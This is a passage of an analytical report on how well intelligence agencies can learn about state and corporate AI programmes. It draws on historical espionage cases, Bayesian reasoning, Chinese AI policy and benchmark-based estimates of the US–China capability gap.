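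Most of the public evidence about Chinese deception is not about AI. Victor describes research showing that the authorities had state and party organisations write social media posts as if they came from ordinary people. Most analysts think China spends much more on defence than its published budget shows. Economists disagree about how accurate its growth figures are, and one sceptical consultancy estimated 2023 growth at about 1.5%, compared with the government's figure of 5%.

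Deception mainly makes collected intelligence less reliable. If a company exaggerates how good its new model is, customers find out when they use it. But a collector who intercepts a report that a ministry's model is a year behind the best American ones may have no way to tell whether the report is accurate, out of date or planted.

Companies can deceive too. The Washington think tank IFP wants US agencies to help AI developers track and mislead the people who spy on them. But a company that misleads its shareholders in the process may face lawsuits, whereas a state can lie to the public with much less legal risk. In practice, both are limited by the need to keep a decoy consistent with the electricity it uses, the equipment its owner buys and the movements of its supposed staff, since a collector who watches all of these may notice a contradiction.

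A state that controls information can also mislead its own officials. American scholars told Victor that their Chinese counterparts admitted censoring themselves and hesitating to give superiors bad news. A spy could therefore steal a genuine internal report and still learn something false, because its author was trying to please a minister.

Fear of deception can distort a collector's judgement even when nobody is deceiving them. Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises the US Congress on competition with China, said he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume this, according to The Washington Times (2025). That may be prudent for planning, but no Chinese release, however weak, could be evidence against the assumption, because a better system could still be hidden.

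### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts distinguish between secrets and mysteries. A secret has a definite answer that someone is hiding, such as a war plan or the number of chips in a guarded building. Victor describes mysteries as abstract puzzles without a concrete answer, and includes leaders' intentions among them. A stolen file could reveal how much computing power a ministry has ordered, but not whether the country's leader would stop a training run if a rival offered to do the same, because the leader may not have decided.

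Part of a rival's future capability is also unknown to the rival. Its engineers can't be sure how good a model will be until they have trained it, so a spy with full access to their plans would be uncertain too.

Victor observes that open sources rarely reveal secrets, such as a classified weapon, but usually supply the basic evidence about mysteries, such as what leaders want. The closing of Chinese sources therefore does most damage to understanding the leadership's intentions, which theft is least able to reveal. President Xi Jinping has also moved decisions into a smaller circle, so fewer of the academics and officials who talk to foreigners know what the leadership thinks. In 2023 the historian Odd Arne Westad judged that insight into decision-making in Beijing was harder to get than at any time in the previous 50 years.

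A mystery can become a secret once a leader signs an order to start a programme, because there is then a document to steal and people who have read it. Analysts can also learn from what a government publishes. The Communist Party controls the Chinese press so tightly that a change in the press's wording can be an early sign of a change in policy.

Company leaders also change their minds, as Anthropic's chief executive did when he postponed a training run. They differ from heads of state mostly in how much they have to explain. They give interviews, answer to boards and raise money by describing their plans. Their statements may be self-serving, but outsiders can compare many of them. If so, a company's plans are much easier to learn than a closed government's, but may be only slightly easier to learn than an open government's.

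### Reasons to expect the opposite

Large organisations leak, and the secrets of a national programme would pass through many people in ministries, armed forces, laboratories and contractors, each of them a possible source. Repression creates grievances as well as fear. China has investigated or removed more than 20 senior military officers since 2023, according to Cohen, and the CIA is trying to recruit officers who are angry about the purges.

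States also depend on outsiders for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, that only three companies make the fast memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. A collector who can't get into a programme may get into one of its suppliers instead. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. A state programme that rented computing in this way would leave records abroad, outside the reach of its own police. Making chips at home would end this dependence on outsiders, but only after years of work on factories that satellites can see.

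The most important objection is that a national programme attracts far more collection than a company does, so outsiders may end up knowing more about it even though each attempt is harder. By 2024 the CIA had more than doubled its spending on China under its director, William Burns. IFP wants US agencies to go further and set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology, which would collect against regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers and the companies that run their computer systems.

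Some of this effort now targets companies too. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could be legitimate targets because it was hard to separate state from private business in China, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026). China condemned the CIA as a "bandit", according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026). A Chinese developer can therefore attract as much intelligence attention as a state programme while being less well protected.

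A small private company may be harder to notice than any ministry. Suppose 50 researchers rent chips in someone else's data centre, sell nothing and publish nothing. They have no building to photograph, few colleagues who might talk, and perhaps no intelligence service that has heard of them. In July 2025 The Washington Times described American policymakers as only slowly acknowledging how little they knew about work inside private laboratories. DeepSeek surprised many of them that year, although it had published papers about its work. However, a company that wants to train the largest models needs investors, suppliers and a great deal of electricity, which make it visible.

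### How much reassurance silence gives

If spies and satellites find no sign of a secret programme, there may be no programme, or they may have missed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weight each possibility deserves. Let *p* be the probability that a programme exists before anyone looks, and *d* the probability that collection would reveal it if it did. With no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is:

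P = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real country. Suppose that *p* is 20%, so 20 out of 100 such cases contain a hidden programme. If collection reveals 80% of the programmes, it finds 16 and misses 4. It finds nothing in 84 cases, and 4 of those contain a programme, so the probability of a programme after finding nothing is about 5%. If collection reveals only 30%, it misses 14, and that probability is 14 out of 94, or about 15%.

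Finding nothing is therefore much weaker evidence that no programme exists when the target is hard. An analyst whose estimate falls only from 20% to 15% has learned little, and a government's threat to detect secret programmes is a weak deterrent. The analyst often doesn't know *d*. If 80% and 30% seem equally likely, collection would miss either 4 or 14 of the 20 programmes, an average of 9, so the probability that a programme exists despite the silence is 9 out of 89, or about 10%.

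More searching helps if the searches are independent. Five methods that each have a 30% chance of success would together miss only about 17% of programmes, which brings the probability down to 4%. Heavy collection against a state could in this way make up for the difficulty of each attempt. But the methods may all fail for the same reason. Satellites, aircraft and electricity records could all miss a programme in an ordinary-looking warehouse with its own power supply, and an analyst who counts them as three independent searches will be too confident.

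Ambiguous signs change the estimate less than they seem to. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret AI programme, and then see a large underground construction site. If they would expect such a site in 60% of cases with a programme and 40% of cases without one, the probability rises only to about 27%. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates about a real site of this kind, a huge military complex near the Chinese capital. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and noted that China would try to conceal any. He is right that the lack of evidence doesn't rule out a programme, but it can't make one more likely.

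## What earlier secret state programmes show

Governments do not publish what they collect on each other's AI programmes, so outsiders cannot check how well secrecy protects those programmes. Outsiders can check this for some older programmes, because archives have opened and former participants have talked. The best-documented ones built nuclear or biological weapons, and the results of spying on them varied widely.

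### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

Few American programmes have had tighter security than the Manhattan Project. Security staff at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but they caught no spies there, according to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015).

At least four Soviet spies worked at the Los Alamos laboratory during the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs volunteered to help Soviet intelligence in Britain in 1941, before he joined the laboratory's Theoretical Division. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, volunteered in 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. These three acted out of communist conviction, and none knew about the other two, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history. An informant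 told the FBI about the fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer, in 1955. The public learned of him only when Klehr and Haynes published *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019), which drew the story from a few dozen pages among tens of thousands of released FBI files.

American counterintelligence had successes elsewhere. When the FBI discovered that the Soviets had approached physicists in Berkeley, officials had some of the physicists drafted into the army, which could then post them away from secret work. German and Japanese intelligence heard only rumours of the bomb, but the programme was a fairly easy target for the Soviet Union, largely because many educated Americans and Britons sympathised with communism and some of them worked on the project.

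The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov concluded without the help of spies that British and American scientists were working on an atomic bomb. He had noticed that they had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

Soviet spies later supplied much of the bomb's design. According to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), their most valuable information was that a plutonium bomb would fizzle if it used the simple "gun" method of firing one piece of material into another. The first Soviet bomb was almost identical to the device the Americans tested in July 1945.

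OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, estimates a year or two. Both cite the historian David Holloway, so the estimates are not independent. Flerov, who had worked on the bomb, said one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), but he had reason to play down the spies' part.

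Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. Soviet scientists repeated the American work, partly because they feared that the stolen papers were a trick. They also had to make their own plutonium, and producing fissile material is most of the work of building a bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran both the project and the secret police, let only the project's scientific director see all the stolen papers and had separate teams check them.

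Stolen information was less useful for the hydrogen bomb. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, by the historian Holloway, describes how American secrets first drew Soviet scientists to the subject. Until early 1954, they pursued a version of an early American design that proved unworkable. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, used their own design.

### Four years out on the Soviet bomb

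American analysts had much less success assessing the Soviet programme. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date (text reproduced in Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the CIA's most probable date.

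The forecast for the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as analysts worked on it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces it from a range of 1950 to 1953, given in October 1946, to a later emphasis on 1953. The CIA repeated the mid-1953 date five days before the Soviet test in August 1949. Burr found that one CIA office repeated it again three weeks after the test, while other American officials were confirming that the explosion had happened.

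The analysts first hoped to follow Soviet physics through published papers, but Soviet security soon made that impossible. They turned to uranium, which they thought they could measure. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, so the analysts concluded that it could not make much plutonium.

Better evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. A source there reported in January 1947 that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, at least 70 times the rate of American production. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear work, to extract uranium metal from ore. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this would suit two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the country didn't have the ore to supply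 them. In fact it had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946.

They also assumed that the Soviet project could move no faster than the American one had, so they called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet test. The test came four months earlier. The comparison left out what the Soviet Union had learned from spies. A government that doesn't know what has been stolen from it will tend to underestimate how fast the other side can progress. In July 1950, six months after Fuchs confessed, a CIA paper still denied that espionage had helped the Soviet project.

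Historians disagree about how much of the failure to blame on Soviet secrecy. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, blames American disdain for Soviet science and the break-up of the wartime intelligence organisation after 1945. McDonnell (2020), in *Spying on the Nazi and Soviet Bombs*, replies that Stalin's state was an immensely tough target. The calcium reports partly support Houghton, because good information got out and analysts discounted it. But those reports could show only the scale of the effort, and the Americans would have needed a source inside the programme to predict the date.

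The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test from physical evidence. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. After more flights and laboratory tests, Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. According to Holloway, the United States knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until that bomb was also detonated.

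### The search for a German bomb

During the Second World War the Americans had made the opposite mistake. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that its scientists knew as much as the Americans and had started earlier. At about that time, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be a high priority, and their scientists continued with a fairly small research project on reactors.

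British intelligence had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a German scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was not on course to produce a bomb. It found the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, too easy to track for a man running a secret crash programme, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not rule one out while reports of uranium stocks remained unexplained.

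Groves had good reason to be cautious, since a mistake could have been catastrophic. But the lack of evidence for a German bomb was more reassuring than he acknowledged. His own project had shown that making a bomb took huge factories, which Germany would have struggled to hide from Allied aircraft and agents.

In Strasbourg in November 1944, the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies, largely settled whether Germany had an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, recalls in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that they found "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. He attributes the success to arriving before anyone could remove or alter the papers. Houghton credits Groves's centralised organisation, while McDonnell points out that the Americans became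 confident only after an invasion gave them access to German laboratories and scientists. McDonnell's explanation is more convincing, because no reorganisation could have given the CIA the same access to Soviet laboratories.

### Biological weapons under civilian cover

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972, as it was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Besides five military sites, the programme used nearly 50 institutes and factories that appeared to do civilian work. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which passed for a pharmaceutical organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says the programme's full size became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

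Western governments had warnings of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Also in 1979, a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous.

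Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in October 1989, had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes. Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, had been Biopreparat's deputy director, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. Internal documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that even after Pasechnik began to talk, Soviet leaders rejected American and British protests and debated how to keep up the deception.

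A director who defected could describe what his institute made, but was a much less reliable source on the leadership's intentions, because Biopreparat's managers did not have clearance for the highest-level decisions, such as how the armed forces planned to use the weapons.

### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government secretly tried to enrich uranium instead. Western agencies followed some of its purchases abroad but missed its largest effort, which used calutrons, electromagnetic machines developed for the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete. When the air campaign began in January 1991, its target list had two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later identified more than 20 with help from an Iraqi defector.

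Vice President Dick Cheney drew a lesson from this in August 2002, recalling that analysts had told him before the 1991 war that Iraq was at least five years from a bomb, when it turned out to be perhaps within a year of one. That October, US intelligence agencies judged in an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

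Much of the evidence was ambiguous. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and they were right. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, described mobile biological weapons laboratories that he later admitted inventing. The CIA relied on German reports of his claims and could not question him itself until 2004.

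UN inspectors who returned to Iraq before the 2003 invasion reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators found no weapons stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq's earlier deception made its later denials hard to believe, even though they were largely true.

### Comparing the cases

| Programme and collector | What the collector wanted | Main means | Conclusion | Reality |
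|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, by the Soviet Union | The design of the bomb | Volunteers inside | Largely correct | A working design, which the Soviet Union copied |
| Soviet atomic bomb, by the United States | The date of the first bomb | Ore surveys, industrial reports | Probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| German atomic bomb, by the Allies | Whether Germany was ahead | Agents, then captured papers | Feared by 1943; ruled out from late 1944 | A small research project |
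| Soviet biological weapons, by the West | Whether the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty | Scattered reports, then defectors | Suspicion, but no idea of the scale | Dozens of sites |
| Iraq before 1991, by the United States | How close it was to a nuclear weapon | Records of purchases | At least five years away | Much closer |
| Iraq in 2002–03, by the United States | Whether it still had banned weapons | Purchases, exiles, old reports | Weapons in stock | None in stock |

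People with inside knowledge contributed most to the correct answers, but the Curveball case shows how badly one unchecked source can mislead. The Soviet Union could compare reports from Fuchs and Hall, who did not know about each other, and could test a stolen design by experiment. The Americans had no such way to test a forecast of the Soviet bomb, which helps explain why they failed to estimate its date even though the Soviet Union succeeded in stealing a design.

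Some estimates were too high and others too low, and reputation influenced the errors. Houghton argues that Americans overrated the German project because they admired German science, and underrated the Soviet one because they looked down on Soviet science. An earlier underestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme made a later overestimate easier to believe.

State control alone did not make a programme hard to penetrate. The American and Soviet bomb projects were both secret government programmes, but the Soviet one operated within a police state, while the American one recruited from a fairly open society. During the war, neither the United States nor Britain had an agent in Moscow. On this evidence, a national AI programme in a democracy might be much easier to penetrate than one in a closed dictatorship.

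None of the targets was a private company, so the cases cannot show directly that states are harder to spy on than firms. The East German study shows that a state can collect a great deal from companies, but it has no comparable figures for a government programme.

These cases are also famous largely because someone was badly wrong or a secret came out. Accurate forecasts attract less attention. In September 1964, for example, the United States publicly warned that China might soon test its first nuclear weapon, and China did so 17 days later. Successful spies who were never caught are missing from the record. The proportion of failures in the table is therefore not a reliable estimate of the usual failure rate.

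### How AI differs from these weapons

McDonnell sees the same uncertainty in today's competition over AI, where governments are again asking how far ahead or behind they are. But private companies do much of the leading work, and foreign analysts can use the models these companies sell as a rough baseline for what a secret programme might achieve. A sudden stop in publishing, which alerted Flerov, is a less useful clue today because AI companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons.

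Stolen model weights could save a thief more time than atomic espionage saved the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, whereas model weights are a finished product. The Soviet experience is a better guide to the theft of training methods, because the thief would still have to train a model.

AI is more like biology than nuclear weapons in that it has many civilian uses. A data centre can serve hospitals or an army, much as Biopreparat's institutes could work on medicines or weapons. A government could also use a secret model for years without doing anything as conspicuous as a nuclear test. American officials learned within weeks of the first Soviet nuclear explosion that they had misjudged the Soviet bomb, but 17 years passed between the signing of the biological weapons treaty and Pasechnik's defection.

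## Developers between company and state in China and the United States

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have investors, customers and competitors, so foreigners can follow them much as they would any company. But the Chinese state can stop their researchers from travelling, control their technology exports and require their help with intelligence work. American developers are more independent of the state, although some of their models now run on classified government networks. None of these developers fits neatly into the category of either company or state programme.

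### Private firms that Beijing can direct

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Moonshot has raised money from private investors. No ministry runs any of these three companies. Chinese company law provides for Communist Party organisations inside firms and requires firms to support their activities, but these organisations do not necessarily have a say in which models a company trains.

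Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief (2026) that Alibaba and Tencent operate under significant government oversight. The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in February. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that DeepSeek had become part of the Chinese military's effort to modernise its healthcare systems. This shows a link between DeepSeek and the military, but it doesn't show that the military commissioned DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

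The state and the companies can also conflict. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' questions to Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

Beijing has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. This year it extended the practice to private AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which relied on unnamed sources. Some founders, researchers and executives now need permission to go abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority. By late September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips.

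Moving abroad does not necessarily free a Chinese company from Beijing's control. Manus, an AI firm, had relocated from China to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while it investigated. Since 15 September, Chinese authorities have also been able to impose exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how broadly China applies this power only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

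These limits give private companies some of the protection of a state programme. A foreign intelligence service can meet a Chinese researcher more safely at a conference in Europe than in Beijing, where the CIA lost its network. A researcher whose family cannot leave is also less likely to defect. But the limits may drive talent away, because an ambitious engineer may emigrate before becoming important enough to need permission.

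### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The rules would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposed bans cover AI agents used in defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", which the state considers especially damaging if leaked.

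According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, frontier models would need a licence if they met any one of several thresholds, including two trillion parameters, 10^26 operations of training compute, or a place in the top ten of a leaderboard. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need a licence on size alone. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply only if the model had also been trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

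The draft would still leave foreigners much to examine. It exempts technology already in the public domain and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Open-source exports could receive automatic licences. The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Colville asks whether the automatic licences will be a formality or a new way to control open models. If officials began refusing these licences, foreign governments would lose their best samples of Chinese AI.

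Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, including transfers under way, so the state is learning more about its own developers before the controls take effect. ChinaTalk expects the registrations to help Beijing decide what to license. The scope of both the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

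### Testing DeepSeek on American computers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign government can test the model on its own computers without the developer seeing the questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April. CAISI (2026) ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that the set-up worked.

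It then compared V4 with American models on nine benchmarks, two of which use private questions. V4 scored 96% or 97% on the three mathematics tests, almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

To combine such results, CAISI gave each model *i* an ability θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty δ_j. The probability that the model solves the task is:

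p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI reported ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

In CAISI's tests, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have picked them to get a particular outcome. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency might have a political agenda, and disputed its finding that the gap was widening. An index from Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap.

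In July, British and American officials tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before Moonshot had released the weights. On average, it completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The officials could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, so the result is less certain.

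Papers can reveal some of the developer's methods that the tests don't. Procurement notices, where foreigners can still read them, may show which ministry or military unit is buying a model and what it wants the model to do.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best. Most published estimates are backward-looking, because forecasts require more assumptions.

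Epoch AI has measured the gap since 2023 using its own capabilities index. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap had narrowed. The most recent estimate, by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, appears in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

| Source | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
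| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open models and closed frontier models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

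Kimi K3's gap is more than three times as long on one index as on the other, partly because Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to short programming tasks and tool use, at which Kimi K3 is strong. The gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models, whatever their country of origin, lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

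Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small difference in scores can take months to close. The gap in Raschka's figures also depends heavily on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it in about March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

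If the best Chinese product is five months behind the best American one, and an American developer has an internal model three months ahead of its product, the real gap is eight months. If a Chinese developer also has an internal model two months ahead of its own product, the gap falls to six. Outsiders usually don't know how far either country's internal models are ahead of its products. Moonshot has a commercial reason to release its best work, because open models have won Chinese companies users abroad, but a model built for the Chinese military might never appear on a leaderboard.

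### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released its R1 model. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said US intelligence agencies were "caught off guard". He accused them of doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and said their penetration of Chinese technology companies was still quite low, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

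DeepSeek had published its V3 model and a detailed technical report in December 2024, so a careful reader would already have known that the company was a serious competitor. A source inside DeepSeek could have told the agencies when R1 was coming and how good it was. But part of the failure was probably a lack of attention to a small private company, which better spying alone would not have fixed.

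In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, acknowledged that the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. He told The Washington Times (2025) that CIA director John Ratcliffe wanted the CIA to return to aggressive operations and stealing secrets. By September 2026 Ellis had described Chinese AI firms as possible targets.

Outsiders can't tell whether the change has worked. Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused another shock in July 2026, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), but public surprise doesn't show what the agencies knew. Agencies may also know about a model without knowing who uses it. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, said in 2025 that there was still a "huge gap" in understanding how far China had used DeepSeek for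 military and intelligence purposes.

### Following Chinese research through published papers

A small team can learn a lot about Chinese AI without spies. In 2023 Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined papers from 2018 to 2022 to check Chinese scientists' claims that they were working towards general AI. Hannas had been the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources.

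The method has eight steps:

1. Choose Chinese and English search terms that cover the field.
2. Run them through academic databases and the internet.
3. Have experts discard irrelevant papers.
4. Use the authors, institutions and funding codes of the remaining papers to search again.
5. Merge the results and work out which person or institution each name refers to.
6. Assess the content and quality of the research.
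7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.

The researchers scored papers to decide whose other work to look for. A paper got two points if an expert considered it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. It needed three points to qualify. The fifth step was surprisingly hard because many Chinese names look alike in Latin letters. The team could not match 30% of first authors on English-language papers to their names in Chinese characters.

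The search found 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Five closely connected Beijing institutions accounted for about 70% of them, and only 66 papers listed an American affiliation. CSET concluded that China's pursuit of general AI was genuine and mostly domestic. But Chan told Congress in 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. Both may be right, since papers show what scientists are studying but not what the leadership will do with the results.

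Hannas and his colleagues acknowledged that countries do not publish their strategic research, that the team had no access to the full text of Chinese theses, and that others could not fully reproduce its experts' choices. In hindsight, a more important limitation was that the method was better suited to finding a state programme staffed by academics than to finding a start-up. The study did not focus on large language models, its data ended before DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and the 12 institutions with the most papers were all universities or research institutes.

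More frequent searches could help with that. An earlier CSET study included a database and a prototype "watchboard" for tracking Chinese AI developments, which other researchers could add to. But the work takes many people, and China has restricted foreign access to the journal archive CSET used, as Victor's study describes. CSET warned that governments unable to follow a rival's research openly would probably try to steal the information.

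### A breach at the CIA

Tools for open-source analysis can be targets too. News emerged in November 2026 that someone had broken into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to analyse public information. The breach did not expose classified material, according to Volz, Pager and Barnes in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*.

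Even so, security specialists explained in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* that a list of analysts' searches could reveal what the agencies were watching and what they had overlooked. If analysts kept returning to one laboratory's papers, for example, Chinese officials could have those papers withdrawn. The system is hard to protect because analysts need the internet to collect the material.

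On 4 December The New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China of using an AI tool called ARTEX against the CIA and other agencies. The Chinese embassy denied the accusation, and Trump played the matter down, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* reports that an FBI alert about ARTEX neither blamed China nor mentioned the breaches. A Chinese engineer released the tool publicly in July, so traces of it are weak evidence of who used it.

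### China's accusations against the United States

China accuses the United States of spying on its companies and research institutes, and has sometimes published technical evidence. In 2022 Chinese investigators said that the NSA had used 41 tools to hack Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. As evidence, they said that the attackers worked during American working hours and used tools similar to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. China's cybersecurity agency made similar accusations in December 2024 about attacks on a materials research institute and a technology company.

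This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence about ARTEX. Other hackers could have used or modified the leaked NSA tools, and they could have worked American hours to hide who they were. The accusation is plausible, because the details fit an NSA operation and the Snowden documents had shown the agency breaking into Huawei, but outsiders cannot confirm it from what China released.

There is less public evidence about AI developers. After DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese security company said that attempts to guess DeepSeek users' passwords came from American internet addresses. Attackers can rent computers in almost any country, so the addresses do not show which government, if any, was responsible. AFP reported that by September 2026 each side was accusing the other of stealing the abilities of its AI models.

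### American developers and the state

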